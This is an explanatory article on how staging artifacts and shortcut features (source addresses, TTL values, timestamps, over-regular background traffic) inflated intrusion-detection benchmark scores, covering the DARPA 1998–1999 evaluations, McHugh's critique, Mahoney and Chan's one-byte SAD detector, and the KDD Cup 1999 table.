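# Shortcut features in intrusion-detection benchmarks, from KDD Cup 1999 to the audit traces used to evaluate AI systems

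## What an intrusion-detection benchmark measures and how a shortcut gets into it

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that reads network traffic or a computer's own records and raises an alarm when it finds a suspected attack. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are collections of recorded activity, part normal and part attack, with a label on each record. A detector's score should reflect how well it recognises attacks. But the people who build a benchmark usually stage both the normal activity and the attacks on their own machines, and the staging can leave marks that let a detector tell the two apart without recognising any attack. Researchers found such marks in KDD Cup 1999, which was the field's standard benchmark for years, and have suspected them in its successors.

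### What the detectors read

Network-based detectors monitor the traffic on a stretch of network. They read either individual packets or network flows, each of which summarizes one connection with fields such as duration, packets and bytes. Host-based detectors monitor a single computer. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists what a host-based detector may read: system logs, running processes, file accesses, configuration changes and the computer's own network traffic. A time-ordered record of such events is an audit trace. Some researchers rebuild the trace as a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes, files and sockets and whose edges are the events between them.

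A signature detector compares each event with a list of patterns from known attacks. One of the handbook's examples is an e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe", a filename used by a known piece of malware. If the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", the signature no longer matches.

An anomaly detector instead builds a profile of normal activity over days or weeks and flags departures from it. For example, web traffic might normally take up 13% of the bandwidth at the network's border during working hours, and the detector alerts an administrator when the share rises well above that. This method can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also raises alarms over harmless new activity, such as a monthly maintenance job that did not run while the detector was building its profile.

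Machine-learning researchers often train a classifier on labelled examples of normal activity and attacks. The classifier uses whatever features separate the two sets, and the training procedure doesn't check why they do.

### How a testbed dataset is made

Real network traffic is hard to obtain for a benchmark. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) surveyed 89 public datasets in *Network Intrusion Datasets* and found that most contain laboratory traffic. Captures from working networks contain private data, and anonymising them removes content that some detectors need. Labelling is harder still, because even experts struggle to tell which connections in a real capture were attacks.

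To produce both normal and attack activity, a team builds a testbed of machines and scripts on a network. Lanfer, Brockmann and Aschenbruck (2025) describe in a technical report how they built one for the WEB-IDS23 dataset. They set up five client machines and five servers in a virtual environment, with a router between them that recorded all traffic. A traffic generator produced the background activity, using scripted bots that browsed a practice web shop, logged in and left feedback, and other scripts that moved files, sent mail and ran remote commands. The generator then launched 13 kinds of attack against the same services, from port scans to malicious database queries. The team turned the recordings into flows with 82 features each and took the labels from the generator's log of what it had launched.

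The last step is to divide the records into training and test data. Many datasets come without a fixed split, as Goldschmidt and Chudá complain, so each user makes a different one and the scores are hard to compare.

Host datasets are built in much the same way. *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (2026) recorded 70 attack sessions and 800 sessions of simulated ordinary use, collecting system, network and browser logs at the same time.

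In this report, "AI safety evaluation dataset" can mean data for testing security tools that use AI. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), for example, recorded audit logs of 25 attack and benign scenarios to test how well language models investigate an attack. The phrase can also mean data for testing whether anyone can detect the misbehaviour of AI agents, programs in which a language model acts on a computer. The sections on the DARPA evaluations, KDD Cup 1999 and its successors, TON_IoT, the provenance datasets and attack labels concern security tools. The section on recorded agent traces concerns misbehaving agents, and the last section draws on both.

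### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision is the share of alarms that are attacks. Recall is the share of attacks that set off an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal records that do. With TP for attacks that raise an alarm, FN for attacks that do not, FP for normal records that raise an alarm and TN for those that do not:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
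- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the attack and normal classes.

Take a detector with a recall of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, and give it 1,000,000 records of which 100 are attacks. It catches 99 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the 999,900 normal records, which is 9,999 false alarms. Precision is 99 / 10,098, or about 1%. The same detector looks very different when attacks are common:

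| Data | Attack records | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 records | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 1,100 records | 100 | 99 | 10 | about 91% |
| The mix in WEB-IDS23, 12,059,749 flows | 11,234,562 | about 11.1 million | about 8,250 | above 99.9% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) calculated how low a detector's false-positive rate must be when intrusions are rare. He assumed a small site that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. A detector that catches every intrusive record would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be. Axelsson admitted that the intrusion counts were guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are quite far off.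 Whether a detector is usable depends mostly on its false-positive rate, and a shortcut can reduce that rate to zero on a benchmark.

### Artifacts and shortcut features

Suppose a team collects 1,000 normal records from machine A and 100 attack records from machine B. A detector with the single rule "raise an alarm if the source is B" flags all 100 attack records and no normal ones, so its precision and recall are both 1 and its false-positive rate is 0. Holding back a random fifth of the records for testing doesn't change these scores, because the held-back records come from the same two machines. But if someone runs exactly the same attack from machine C, the detector misses it, and recall on that attack is 0. If an ordinary user uses machine B, everything that person does raises a false alarm.

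The link between machine B and the attack label is an artifact, meaning a regularity that comes from how people produced or recorded the data rather than from the activity the data represent. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) lists artifacts that correlate with the label among the common pitfalls of host-based detection datasets. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, formally defines a data artifact as a pair of a label y and an attribute a for which P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), so that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. In the invented data, P(attack) is 100/1,100, or about 0.09, and P(attack | source is B) is 1. The inequality alone is too broad for intrusion detection because a genuine sign of attack also satisfies it, so the definition must include the cause of the association.

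*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard reference on shortcut features, defines them as features that help on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using training images in which stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same layout but does no better than chance when the shapes move, because it learned position instead of shape. Testing on more images with the original layout would not reveal this.

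A shortcut feature in an intrusion-detection benchmark is an input that predicts the label through an artifact of the benchmark and does not predict it outside the benchmark. *UNMASK* distinguishes the presence of such a feature from a model's reliance on it, since a trained model may use only some of the artifacts in its data.

A feature that fails on new data is not necessarily a shortcut, though. The "freepics.exe" signature also fails on new data, but it is a legitimate, if narrow, indicator of attack. The test is what has to change before the feature stops working. The signature fails when the attacker does something different, while the rule "source is B" fails when the attacker does exactly the same thing from another desk. The setting matters too. A company that has traced a live campaign to one address may sensibly treat that address as evidence, at least for a while. *Dos and Don'ts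 of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "spurious correlations" for artifacts that let a model separate the classes without solving the security problem. It notes that a correlation that is spurious in one setting can be a valid signal in another, and so advises researchers to state in advance what the detector should pick up.

Arp and colleagues, who also ran an experiment on a network dataset, measured the effect in Android malware detection. They trained a known classifier, DREBIN, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, then repeated the experiment with both harmless and malicious apps from Google Play. Recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846, while accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980. One of the five features that counted most towards "harmless" was the address play.google.com, so the classifier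 had partly been sorting apps by the store they came from. Of the 30 security papers they reviewed, a fifth clearly had this problem. In others they could not tell, because the papers did not try to explain the model's decisions.

### Four routes into the data

Shortcuts enter an intrusion benchmark by four main routes: source identity, recording time, over-regular background and the labelling rule.

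In the invented example, the shortcut comes from source identity, and real datasets come close to this. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, audited CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a recent benchmark of 3.6 million flows from a testbed of connected devices. They set aside ARP spoofing, an attack in which the attacker relays other machines' traffic, and found that 99.50% of the remaining 680,865 attack flows came from a single machine. Models could use this as a shortcut, but they may not have relied on it much. When Roy and Minu removed the six fields that identify hosts, the macro-F1 of LightGBM, a widely used decision-tree method, fell only from 88.36% to 88.07%. However, recall for covert check-in messages hidden among ordinary domain-name lookups fell from 27.78% with all features to zero with features of flow behaviour alone. Roy and Minu attribute this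 drop to a memorised address. They may be right, but the smaller feature set also lacks port numbers and protocol fields, so the comparison does not isolate the address. In WEB-IDS23, Lanfer and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of shortcut by having every client machine act as both an ordinary user and an attacker at different times.

Recording time can also become a shortcut, because it is convenient to record quiet days first and attacks afterwards. *CICAPT-IIOT* (2024), a provenance dataset for industrial devices, recorded four days of normal operation and then three days of attack. In CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, each attack type has its own range of dates. When Roy and Minu added timestamps to the behavioural features, LightGBM's macro-F1 rose from 92.58% to 99.28%, and its recall on ARP spoofing from 35.66% to 99.50%. LightGBM uses decision trees, which can split time into intervals and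 so isolate the days on which an attack ran. A linear model, which has only one weight for each timestamp feature, gained nothing. Even after the timestamps are deleted, a model can infer the date from any quantity that gradually rises during a recording, such as a process number.

Scripts can make background activity too regular. If a handful of programs produce all the normal activity, with the same pauses and the same page sizes, then anything that departs from the scripts is an attack, and an anomaly detector can achieve a lower false-positive rate than it could in a real office. *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025) counts highly repetitive data among the "bad data design smells" of synthetic benchmarks, and reports dataset artifacts that degraded classification accuracy by over 90%. The 25 audit-log scenarios for language models were deliberately recorded with no other user activity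 during the attack or benign steps, which makes labelling cleaner but also means that no attack is mixed in with ordinary work.

The labelling rule is the least visible way for a shortcut to enter a benchmark. Suppose a team labels everything the attacker's machine sent between two and three o'clock as an attack. A detector that learns this rule from the address and hour gets a perfect score, even though some of the labels are wrong because, as Goldschmidt and Chudá point out, an infected machine also keeps sending harmless traffic. A log of launched attacks is a better basis for labels but also has gaps. In a reverse shell, the attacker sends a request that makes the victim open a second connection back to the attacker. WEB-IDS23 has no way to link the two flows, and the first one, when encrypted, should look like any other request. Lanfer and colleagues therefore warn that a detector that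 spots this attack from a single flow has probably overfitted.

### The random split

Users of a dataset can add another problem by assigning flows to training and test data at random. Flows from one recording session then land in both sets, and the model can recognise the session instead of the attack. A session-disjoint split, which keeps each session entirely in one set, prevents this. Roy and Minu compared the two splits on CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, whose attack recordings come from 126 sessions. With host identifiers removed, LightGBM's attack recall was 79.65% under the session-disjoint split and 93.65% under the random one.

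Their other results don't fit well with the usual claim that random splits inflate scores. With behavioural features alone, precision on attacks was 73.44% under the random split and 86.78% under the session-disjoint split, and macro-F1 was also lower under the random split, at 88.65% against 92.58%. Macro-F1 was higher under the random split for only one of the four feature sets, by 0.29 points. The session-disjoint results without timestamps had standard deviations of six to eight points across the three random seeds, so the smaller gaps mean little.

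Shortcuts can still get in by the other routes when the split is session-disjoint. The macro-F1 of 99.28% with timestamps came from such a split. The test sessions were new to the model, but they came from the same periods as the training sessions.

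## 1998 to 2003: the DARPA evaluations and the artifacts found in their simulated traffic

In the late 1990s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was funding several groups that built intrusion detectors and wanted to compare their systems. MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran evaluations for the agency in 1998 and 1999 and released the recordings, which became the largest public benchmark in the field. In 2003 two researchers showed that a program reading a single byte of each packet could compete with the best systems from the 1999 evaluation.

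### Why the laboratory simulated its traffic

Earlier tests had been small. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, lists two early studies that tried at most three detectors on four kinds of attack, and a magazine's comparison of ten commercial products that did not measure false alarms. To measure false alarms, the laboratory needed weeks of normal activity around the attacks. Attacking working Air Force machines would have disrupted them, and releasing recordings of real traffic would have exposed private data, so the laboratory generated both the attacks and the background activity on a testbed.

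The testbed represented a fictional Air Force base called Eyrie. A router separated the base from a simulated internet. The base had four victim computers, running Linux, SunOS, Solaris and Windows NT. Programs imitated programmers, secretaries and managers who browsed the web, sent mail, moved files and logged in to remote machines. A modified version of Linux let a few real computers appear as thousands, each with its own IP address. People did the tasks that were too complicated to script.

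The laboratory tried to make the traffic realistic. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000), in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, list ten properties they matched to traffic from one Air Force base in early 1998. These include the number of connections per day, how traffic rose and fell over the day, the frequency of different Unix commands and how often users mistyped their passwords. They also adjusted the words in mail and file transfers so that ASIM, a detector the Air Force was using at the time, would raise false alarms about as often as it did in service.

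The list does not include packet headers, which contain the addresses, counters and options that computers attach to every packet they send. The operating systems of the few machines that generated the traffic produced these headers, and the laboratory did not simulate them. This probably explains much of the regularity that researchers later found in the headers.

### Five weeks of data and 100 false alarms

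The 1998 round had seven weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, with more than 300 attacks of 38 types. The organisers of a data-mining contest turned part of this data into the KDD Cup 1999 table. For 1999 the laboratory added the Windows NT victim, a second recorder inside the base and, at participants' request, attack-free weeks for training anomaly detectors.

| Week of the 1999 data | Attacks | Purpose |
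|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | none | training anomaly detectors |
| 2 | 43 labelled attacks of 18 types | developing and tuning systems |
| 4 and 5 | 201 attacks of 58 types, 40 of them new | testing |

Each week had five days of recordings. Participants received the network traffic from both sides of the router, audit logs from the Solaris and Windows NT machines, and nightly listings of the victims' files. Eight research groups entered 18 systems.

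In 1998 participants had to say which connections and packets were attacks, and matching alarms to connections proved awkward. In 1999 an alarm needed only a date, a time, the victim's address and a confidence score. It counted as a detection if it had the right victim address and fell during the attack or within 60 seconds of it. Several alarms for one attack counted as one detection. The laboratory judged each system only on the attacks its developers had said it should detect, and ignored any alarms it raised during other attacks. It then set the score threshold to allow at most ten false alarms a day, or 100 over the ten test days.

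Under these rules the top four systems detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks within their scope, but those scopes differed widely. Lippmann and colleagues reported that two expert systems that read both network and host data found 85 of 169 attacks and 81 of 173. A data-mining system that read only network traffic found 41 of 102, and a program that inspected the Solaris file system each night found 15 of 27.

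Old attacks were much easier to find than new ones. Lippmann and colleagues report that the best system in each attack category had an average detection rate of 72% for old attacks carried out openly and 19% for new ones. Every system missed all instances of ten attack types.

Most systems produced well under ten false alarms a day, but the laboratory itself warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. Lippmann and colleagues attributed the low rates to light traffic, a fairly constant mix of services and the three weeks of data that developers could use to tune their systems. They planned to check the rates on live traffic.

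### What McHugh showed and what he asked

*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a long critique by McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University, appeared in November 2000. It concentrated on the 1998 network data and relied on what the laboratory had published.

On four days that McHugh sampled, the simulated traffic averaged between 8.8 and 51.4 kilobits per second, while one building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged about 500. The laboratory did not dispute that its traffic was light. Its own figure for 1999, 411 megabytes a day, is about 40 kilobits per second, and Lippmann and colleagues answered that this was representative of the Air Force data from 1998. The comparison with a university shows that the false-alarm counts would not carry over to a busier network, where McHugh thought they might be ten to a hundred times higher, but it doesn't show that the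 simulation was unfaithful.

McHugh also found that 45 attacks in the 1998 test data went to one Solaris machine and 28 to one Linux machine, while most of the simulated computers on the base faced nothing worse than a scan. A participant could have noticed this pattern in the training data and told a detector to watch only the usual victims, which would have cut false alarms without making the detector any better at recognising attacks. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this. Probes were by far the most common kind of attack in practice, but the evaluation included only 64 of them, compared with 114, 34 and 99 attacks in the laboratory's other three categories. A single detection rate over all the attacks would therefore be a poor guide to performance in the field.

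McHugh also criticized the scoring. DARPA had set a goal of 0.1% for false alarms, and he questioned what the percentage was measured against. A detector that judges every packet makes many more decisions than one that judges whole connections, so ten false alarms are a smaller percentage for the packet detector. The laboratory had avoided this problem by plotting detections against false alarms per day. But that number depends on how fast the traffic arrives, and McHugh pointed out that anyone could change it by rewriting the timestamps.

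He mostly had questions about the background traffic. He found no published evidence that a detector would raise false alarms on the synthetic traffic as it would on real traffic, and he considered this the most serious gap because false alarms were half of the result. The later account of the ASIM adjustment fills part of that gap, but only for a detector that searches for keywords. He also asked whether the laboratory had included what network researchers call "crud", the malformed and odd-looking packets that faulty but harmless software constantly sends, but he couldn't tell from the public record. He also couldn't tell whether the network's very simple layout had affected the results.

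McHugh was unsure whether any of this mattered ("Perhaps and perhaps not") and left it to the laboratory to show that it did not. He accepted the finding that detectors miss new attacks, because it hardly depends on the background traffic, but thought the laboratory could have reached it with far less work.

### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan (2003) answered some of these questions with data in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*. They had built four anomaly detectors at the Florida Institute of Technology and tested them on the 1999 recordings. The detectors did well, but often for reasons that made no sense. For example, they caught attacks on public web servers because the attacker's address was new, although a public web server gets new visitors all day.

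To see how far such accidents could go, Mahoney and Chan wrote a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". They called it SAD, for Simple Anomaly Detector. It reads only the packets with which outside computers ask to open a connection to the base, and only one byte of each, chosen in advance. A byte has 256 possible values. SAD works as follows:

1. During training on attack-free traffic, it notes which of the 256 values occur at least once.
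2. During testing, it treats any value that it did not meet in training as an anomaly.
3. It raises an alarm unless there was another anomaly in the previous 60 seconds.

Suppose the chosen byte is the third byte of the sender's address, which is 113 in 203.0.113.7. If no address in the training week had 113 in that position, SAD raises an alarm when this sender requests a connection, regardless of what the sender does next.

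Mahoney and Chan trained SAD on week 1 and tried it on week 2, keeping every byte with which it detected at least one attack per ten false alarms. They then trained the versions of SAD that used these bytes on week 3 and tested them on weeks 4 and 5, in which 177 of the 201 attacks had left traces in the traffic recorded inside the base. They therefore chose the bytes before the final test, although they already knew from their earlier detectors which fields looked suspicious.

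Finally, they repeated the test with real traffic from a university server mixed into both the training and test weeks. The table gives the attacks found and the false alarms for some of the bytes.

| Byte that SAD reads | Simulated traffic: attacks / false alarms | Real traffic mixed in: attacks / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Source address, 1st byte | 64 / 41 | 4 / 0 |
| Source address, 2nd byte | 67 / 42 | 0 / 0 |
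| Source address, 3rd byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Source address, 4th byte | 71 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| Time to live (TTL) | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |
| TCP options, 4th byte | 15 / 2 | 0 / 255 |

Using the third byte of the source address, SAD detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) and raised 43 false alarms, fewer than the 100 the rules allowed. That would have put it among the leaders in 1999, though the comparison is inexact because the laboratory scored each competitor on its own list of attacks, while SAD was scored on all 177.

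The zeros in the last column mean that SAD raised no alarms. Once the training data included the university's visitors, it already contained every value of that byte found in the test weeks. SAD still detects four attacks using the first byte, which is a sensible result. All four are instances of Neptune, which floods a server with connection requests under forged sender addresses, and those addresses came from an unused part of the address space.

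SAD exploited a fault in the inputs, not the labels. It learned from traffic without attacks, and used labels only to choose promising bytes and to count its score. It would have found the attacks just as easily if someone had corrected the labelled start time and victim of every attack in weeks 4 and 5, because the attacks would still have come from addresses that the normal traffic never used. Two of the routes described earlier, source identity and over-regular background, combined here, since a new address reveals an attack only if normal users hardly ever have one.

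### Why attack packets differed by one

The TTL result has a different cause. Every IP packet carries a time-to-live field, a one-byte counter that stops packets from circulating forever when a router is misconfigured. The sender sets a starting value, each router along the path subtracts one, and the router that brings it to zero discards the packet. The TTL at any point is therefore the starting value minus the number of routers passed.

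In the 1999 data, packets from seven otherwise unrelated attacks had TTL values of 253 or 126, which never occurred in the training traffic. *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful* (Brugger, 2007) gives 254 and 127 as the values for nearly all harmless packets. Operating systems commonly start the TTL at 255 or 128, so the harmless packets appear to have passed through one router and the attack packets through two.

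Mahoney and Chan believed that the laboratory had generated attacks and background activity on different physical machines, even where the two shared an IP address. The laboratory's own account supports this. Lippmann and colleagues ran nearly all attacks from one dedicated machine so that they could record its traffic separately and check each attack more easily. Whenever this machine took on a new IP address, software changed the routing tables to match, but its packets still started from the same place in the network. One extra router on that path would produce exactly the observed difference, though neither paper traces the route. If this is the explanation, the artifact came from the laboratory's effort to establish accurate ground truth.

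A rule based on this difference detects where the attacker's machine was connected, and would miss the same attack from one router closer. The rule also works less well on a real network. University visitors connect from many different distances and use many different systems, so many TTL values are normal and new ones keep appearing. In the mixed test, SAD's detections on this byte fell from 24 to 5 and its false alarms rose from 4 to 43.

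Brugger overstates the pattern in writing that all the malicious packets had the telltale TTL values, and others have repeated the claim. If it were true, SAD should have found far more than 24 attacks using the TTL byte, since it found 79 using a byte of the address.

### Simulated and real traffic compared

To find out why SAD had worked, Mahoney and Chan compared the attack-free weeks with traffic to their computer science department's main server. They had recorded 50 stretches of two million packets each on weekdays between September and December 2002. For each field they counted the distinct values, a number they call *r*.

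| Field | Distinct values, simulated | Distinct values, real |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of outside clients | 29 | 24,924 |
| TTL | 9 | 177 |
| First four bytes of TCP options | 1 | 103 |
| TCP window size | 7 | 523 |
| Browser or program named in web requests | 5 | 807 |
| Version named by SSH (secure login) clients | 1 | 32 |

TCP options are extra settings that a computer may attach when it opens a connection. They were the same four bytes in all 50,650 simulated requests, while in the real requests their length varied from 0 to 28 bytes.

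The real sample was about four times as large, with 210,297 connection requests, but that can't account for 860 times as many addresses. New addresses also kept appearing in the real traffic, where 53% first appeared in the second half. In the simulation, half of the 29 addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. Of the real addresses, 45% belonged to visitors who connected only once, which no simulated client did. The testbed imitated thousands of outside computers, but most were web sites, which receive connections rather than open them.

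These counts matter because many anomaly detectors use them directly. Mahoney and Chan's own detectors give a value that they have never seen before the score

t · n / r

where t is the time since the last anomaly in that field, n is the number of training examples and r is the number of distinct values among them. Take the training sequence A, A, B, B, B, followed by C. The last surprise was the first B, three steps earlier, so t = 3. With n = 5 and r = 2, the score for C is 3 × 5 / 2 = 7.5. A field with many examples and few values gives new values a very high score. In the simulated traffic, where r is small and soon stops growing, such scores rarely go to harmless packets. In real traffic, r keeps growing and each new harmless value is a possible false alarm.

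McHugh had asked about crud, meaning damaged or unusual packets, and Mahoney and Chan found none of the kinds they looked for in the simulated background traffic. It had no fragmented packets, against 0.45% in the real traffic, and no leftover data in unused header fields. They also checked 12 million simulated packets from week 3 for checksum errors, which show that a packet was damaged, and found none. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, used a different tool and also found a lack of damaged or unusual packets. They added that the data varied extremely over time, which is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's description of its traffic as relatively stationary.

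This tidiness made two mail attacks easy to detect. Mail programs normally open a conversation with a greeting command, HELO or EHLO. In the simulated traffic, every harmless mail connection did so, and the only ones that did not were the two attacks, a flood of messages and a break-in through the mail server. A detector could catch both by flagging connections without a greeting, even though the greeting has nothing to do with either attack and an attacker could easily add it. In the real traffic, 3% of mail requests began without one, so the rule would also have regularly flagged ordinary mail.

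One of the faults was in a simulated attack, Smurf, rather than in the background traffic. In a Smurf attack, the attacker sends requests to a whole network with the victim's address forged as the source, and the replies flood the victim. The laboratory simulated this attack without using the published attack code, and the simulated packets had checksum errors that a detector could pick up. In a real attack, the replies come from uninvolved computers and would normally have valid checksums.

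### Mixing in real traffic

The laboratory had spent a great deal on these recordings, and Mahoney and Chan wanted to repair them. They thought the attacks were mostly sound, but that nobody could simulate internet traffic accurately. So they kept the labelled attacks and the simulated background, and added one hour of real background traffic for each simulated hour. They shifted the timestamps so that the real and simulated traffic seemed to occur at the same time.

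It can stay because of how distinct values add up. Let r_S be the number of distinct values of a field in the simulated traffic, r_R the number in the real traffic and r_M the number in the mixture. Then

max(r_S, r_R) ≤ r_M ≤ r_S + r_R

The simulated traffic has 29 distinct client addresses and the real traffic has 24,924, so a mixture of the two has between 24,924 and 24,953. The simulated addresses barely change the total, and new addresses appear routinely in the mixture, as they do in real traffic. Mixing the traffic does not require knowing in advance which fields have artifacts.

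The method fails where the real traffic adds little or nothing to the simulated traffic. The university server had no telnet traffic (an old form of remote login) and very little file transfer, so artifacts in those services would remain. Because it was a single machine, it also added only one destination address to the simulated base's 16. Worse, a detector could use such differences to tell the two sources apart and model the simulated traffic separately. Mahoney and Chan therefore had to examine each detector and change either its rules or the data. For SPADE, a detector that scores how rare a combination of addresses and ports is, they randomly replaced the real server's address with the addresses of the four victims.

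Mahoney and Chan tested SPADE and four detectors of their own. PHAD and NETAD examine single packets, while ALAD and LERAD examine whole connections. For each attack found, they judged whether the field that gave it away was related to the attack. For example, they accepted an unusual source address as evidence if the attacker had forged it or was attacking a service that requires a login, but not if the target was a public web server. They call these criteria "somewhat subjective".

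| Detector | Simulated traffic: plausible / all detections | Real traffic mixed in: plausible / all detections |
|---|---|---|
| SPADE, using source address | 2 / 6 | 1 / 1 |
| PHAD | 31 / 51 | 19 / 23 |
| ALAD | 16 / 47 | 10 / 12 |
| LERAD | 49 / 87 | 25 / 30 |
| NETAD | 61 / 128 | 27 / 41 |

The limit was 100 false alarms, except for SPADE, which was allowed 200 because it detected so little. The plausible share of detections rose in every case. For the four Florida detectors combined, implausible detections fell from 156 to 25.

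But plausible detections also fell, from 157 to 81, so the mixing removed a good deal besides artifacts. This is partly because attacks are harder to detect in real traffic. LERAD learns rules from the training data and discards any rule that raises a false alarm near the end of training. It discarded 10% to 20% of its rules on the simulated traffic and half on the mixture. It also lost all eight source-address detections that Mahoney and Chan considered plausible, including detections of password guessing, along with 18 implausible ones. An unfamiliar address may well be informative for a login service, but the detector could no longer pick it out among thousands of unfamiliar web visitors.

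In the SPADE mode that uses the source address, detections fell from six to one or two in the three mixtures tested. The default mode, which uses only the destination address and port, had eight detections before mixing and seven to nine after. This is what one would expect if the source address was the artifact, though with so few detections it is only a hint.

The remedy relies on traffic from one server at one university, recorded three years after the simulation. A public web server draws more strangers than many networks do, and software had changed since the simulation, so the gap between 29 and 24,924 addresses partly reflects the choice of comparison. The server's firewall presumably kept out some of the odd traffic, but the recordings still contained attacks. Mahoney and Chan found 33 suspicious web requests, including a probe for a back door left by the Code Red worm, and did not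 remove them. A detector trained on such requests may learn to accept similar attacks, which would lower its score on the mixed traffic. Because the university could not release its traffic, other researchers could repeat the method only with their own recordings.

SAD's score on the simulated traffic involved no university data, so none of this affects it. In that traffic, 79 attacks, many of them on public services, stood out by one byte of the sender's address, but this is true only of the laboratory's recordings. How badly a detector would do elsewhere depends on the network.

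The finding is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Mahoney and Chan examined only the traffic recorded inside the base in 1999. They did not test the outside recordings or the 1998 data, but expected the same problem in both because the laboratory had produced them in the same way. They also left out the host audit logs, as McHugh largely had, and thought these might be free of the problem because real computers running real software had written them.

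According to Brugger, by 2007 many security researchers would reject a paper that relied only on the DARPA data, while data-mining researchers kept using the KDD Cup table. Brugger had tested Snort, a widely used signature detector, on the DARPA recordings and still thought them useful for measuring how many attacks a detector catches, but worthless for measuring false alarms. That is reasonable for Snort, whose rules people write from knowledge of the attacks, but not for an anomaly detector that learns what is normal from the recordings. Artifacts can cause such a detector to flag attacks, as they did with SAD.

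## 1999 to 2009: the KDD Cup 1999 table and its repair as NSL-KDD

In 1999 the organisers of the KDD (Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining) conference chose intrusion detection as their contest task. Contestants received a table made from the 1998 DARPA recordings, with one row for each connection, so they did not have to work with packets. Researchers have used the table as a ready-made benchmark ever since. It leaves out the packet fields with the best-known artifacts, but it keeps other artifacts of the simulation and adds new faults.

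### From packets to 41 features

Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University and Wenke Lee of North Carolina State University supplied the data. According to the official task description, the UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, seven weeks of training traffic yielded about five million connection records, and two weeks of test traffic yielded about two million. The contest used 311,029 of the test records.

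A connection is a series of packets between two addresses, with a definite start and end. Stolfo, Lee and their colleagues used Bro, a network monitoring program, to reassemble connections from the packets. They described each connection with 41 features and a label, which was either "normal" or the name of one attack.

| Feature group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 9 | duration, service, bytes sent each way, number of "wrong" fragments |
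| Content | 13 | failed logins, whether the user obtained full control of the machine |
| Traffic, last two seconds | 9 | connections to the same host, share of them that failed |
| Traffic, last 100 connections | 10 | the same kinds of count and share, for connections to the same host |

The traffic features are included because floods and scans open many connections in a short time. A slow scan might try one port a minute, so the last group of features covers a set number of connections instead of a set number of seconds. A break-in often takes only one connection, and the content features record signs of it in the text that the two computers exchange.

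The table has no start times, addresses or port numbers. Without these or the original scripts, nobody could easily check the records against the packets. In *KDD 1999 generation faults*, Al Tobi and Duncan (2018) checked the Telnet records by matching each connection's duration and the number of bytes sent in each direction. About half of the 4,277 Telnet records had a unique combination of these three values.

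The attacks fall into four classes. Denial-of-service (DoS) attacks overload or crash a machine, and probes scan for weaknesses. In a remote-to-local (R2L) attack, an outsider gains access to a machine, for example by guessing a password. In a user-to-root (U2R) attack, someone with an ordinary account takes full control. The test data include 14 attack types that are not in the training data.

### How the contest scored its entries

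Contestants had to assign each test record to one of the four attack classes or to "normal". Each mistake had a cost:

| Mistake | Cost |
|---|---|
| Calling an R2L attack normal | 4 |
| Calling a U2R attack normal | 3 |
| Confusing normal traffic with a probe, in either direction | 1 |
| Calling a DoS attack a probe | 1 |
| Any other mistake | 2 |

The score was the average cost per record, so lower was better. Elkan (1999), in *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest*, reports that the best of 24 entries scored 0.2331. One contestant gave each test record the label of the most similar training record, a method called 1-nearest neighbour, and scored 0.2523. Only nine entries did better, six of them by a statistically significant margin.

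The winning entry recognised 97.1% of the DoS records but only 8.4% of the R2L records. R2L attacks made up about 5% of the test data but, by Elkan's figures, accounted for 81% of the winner's total cost. Plain accuracy barely reflects this weakness. It was 92.7% for the winner and 92.3% for 1-nearest neighbour.

### Which artifacts carried over

A detector trained on this table cannot have learned the TTL difference described in the previous section, because none of the 41 features contains the TTL. The table also lacks the source address, TCP window size and TCP options. It was built from the 1998 recordings, while Mahoney and Chan found the TTL difference in those from 1999. Brugger still applied their finding to the KDD table, which is a mistake if it means that KDD detectors exploit the TTL.

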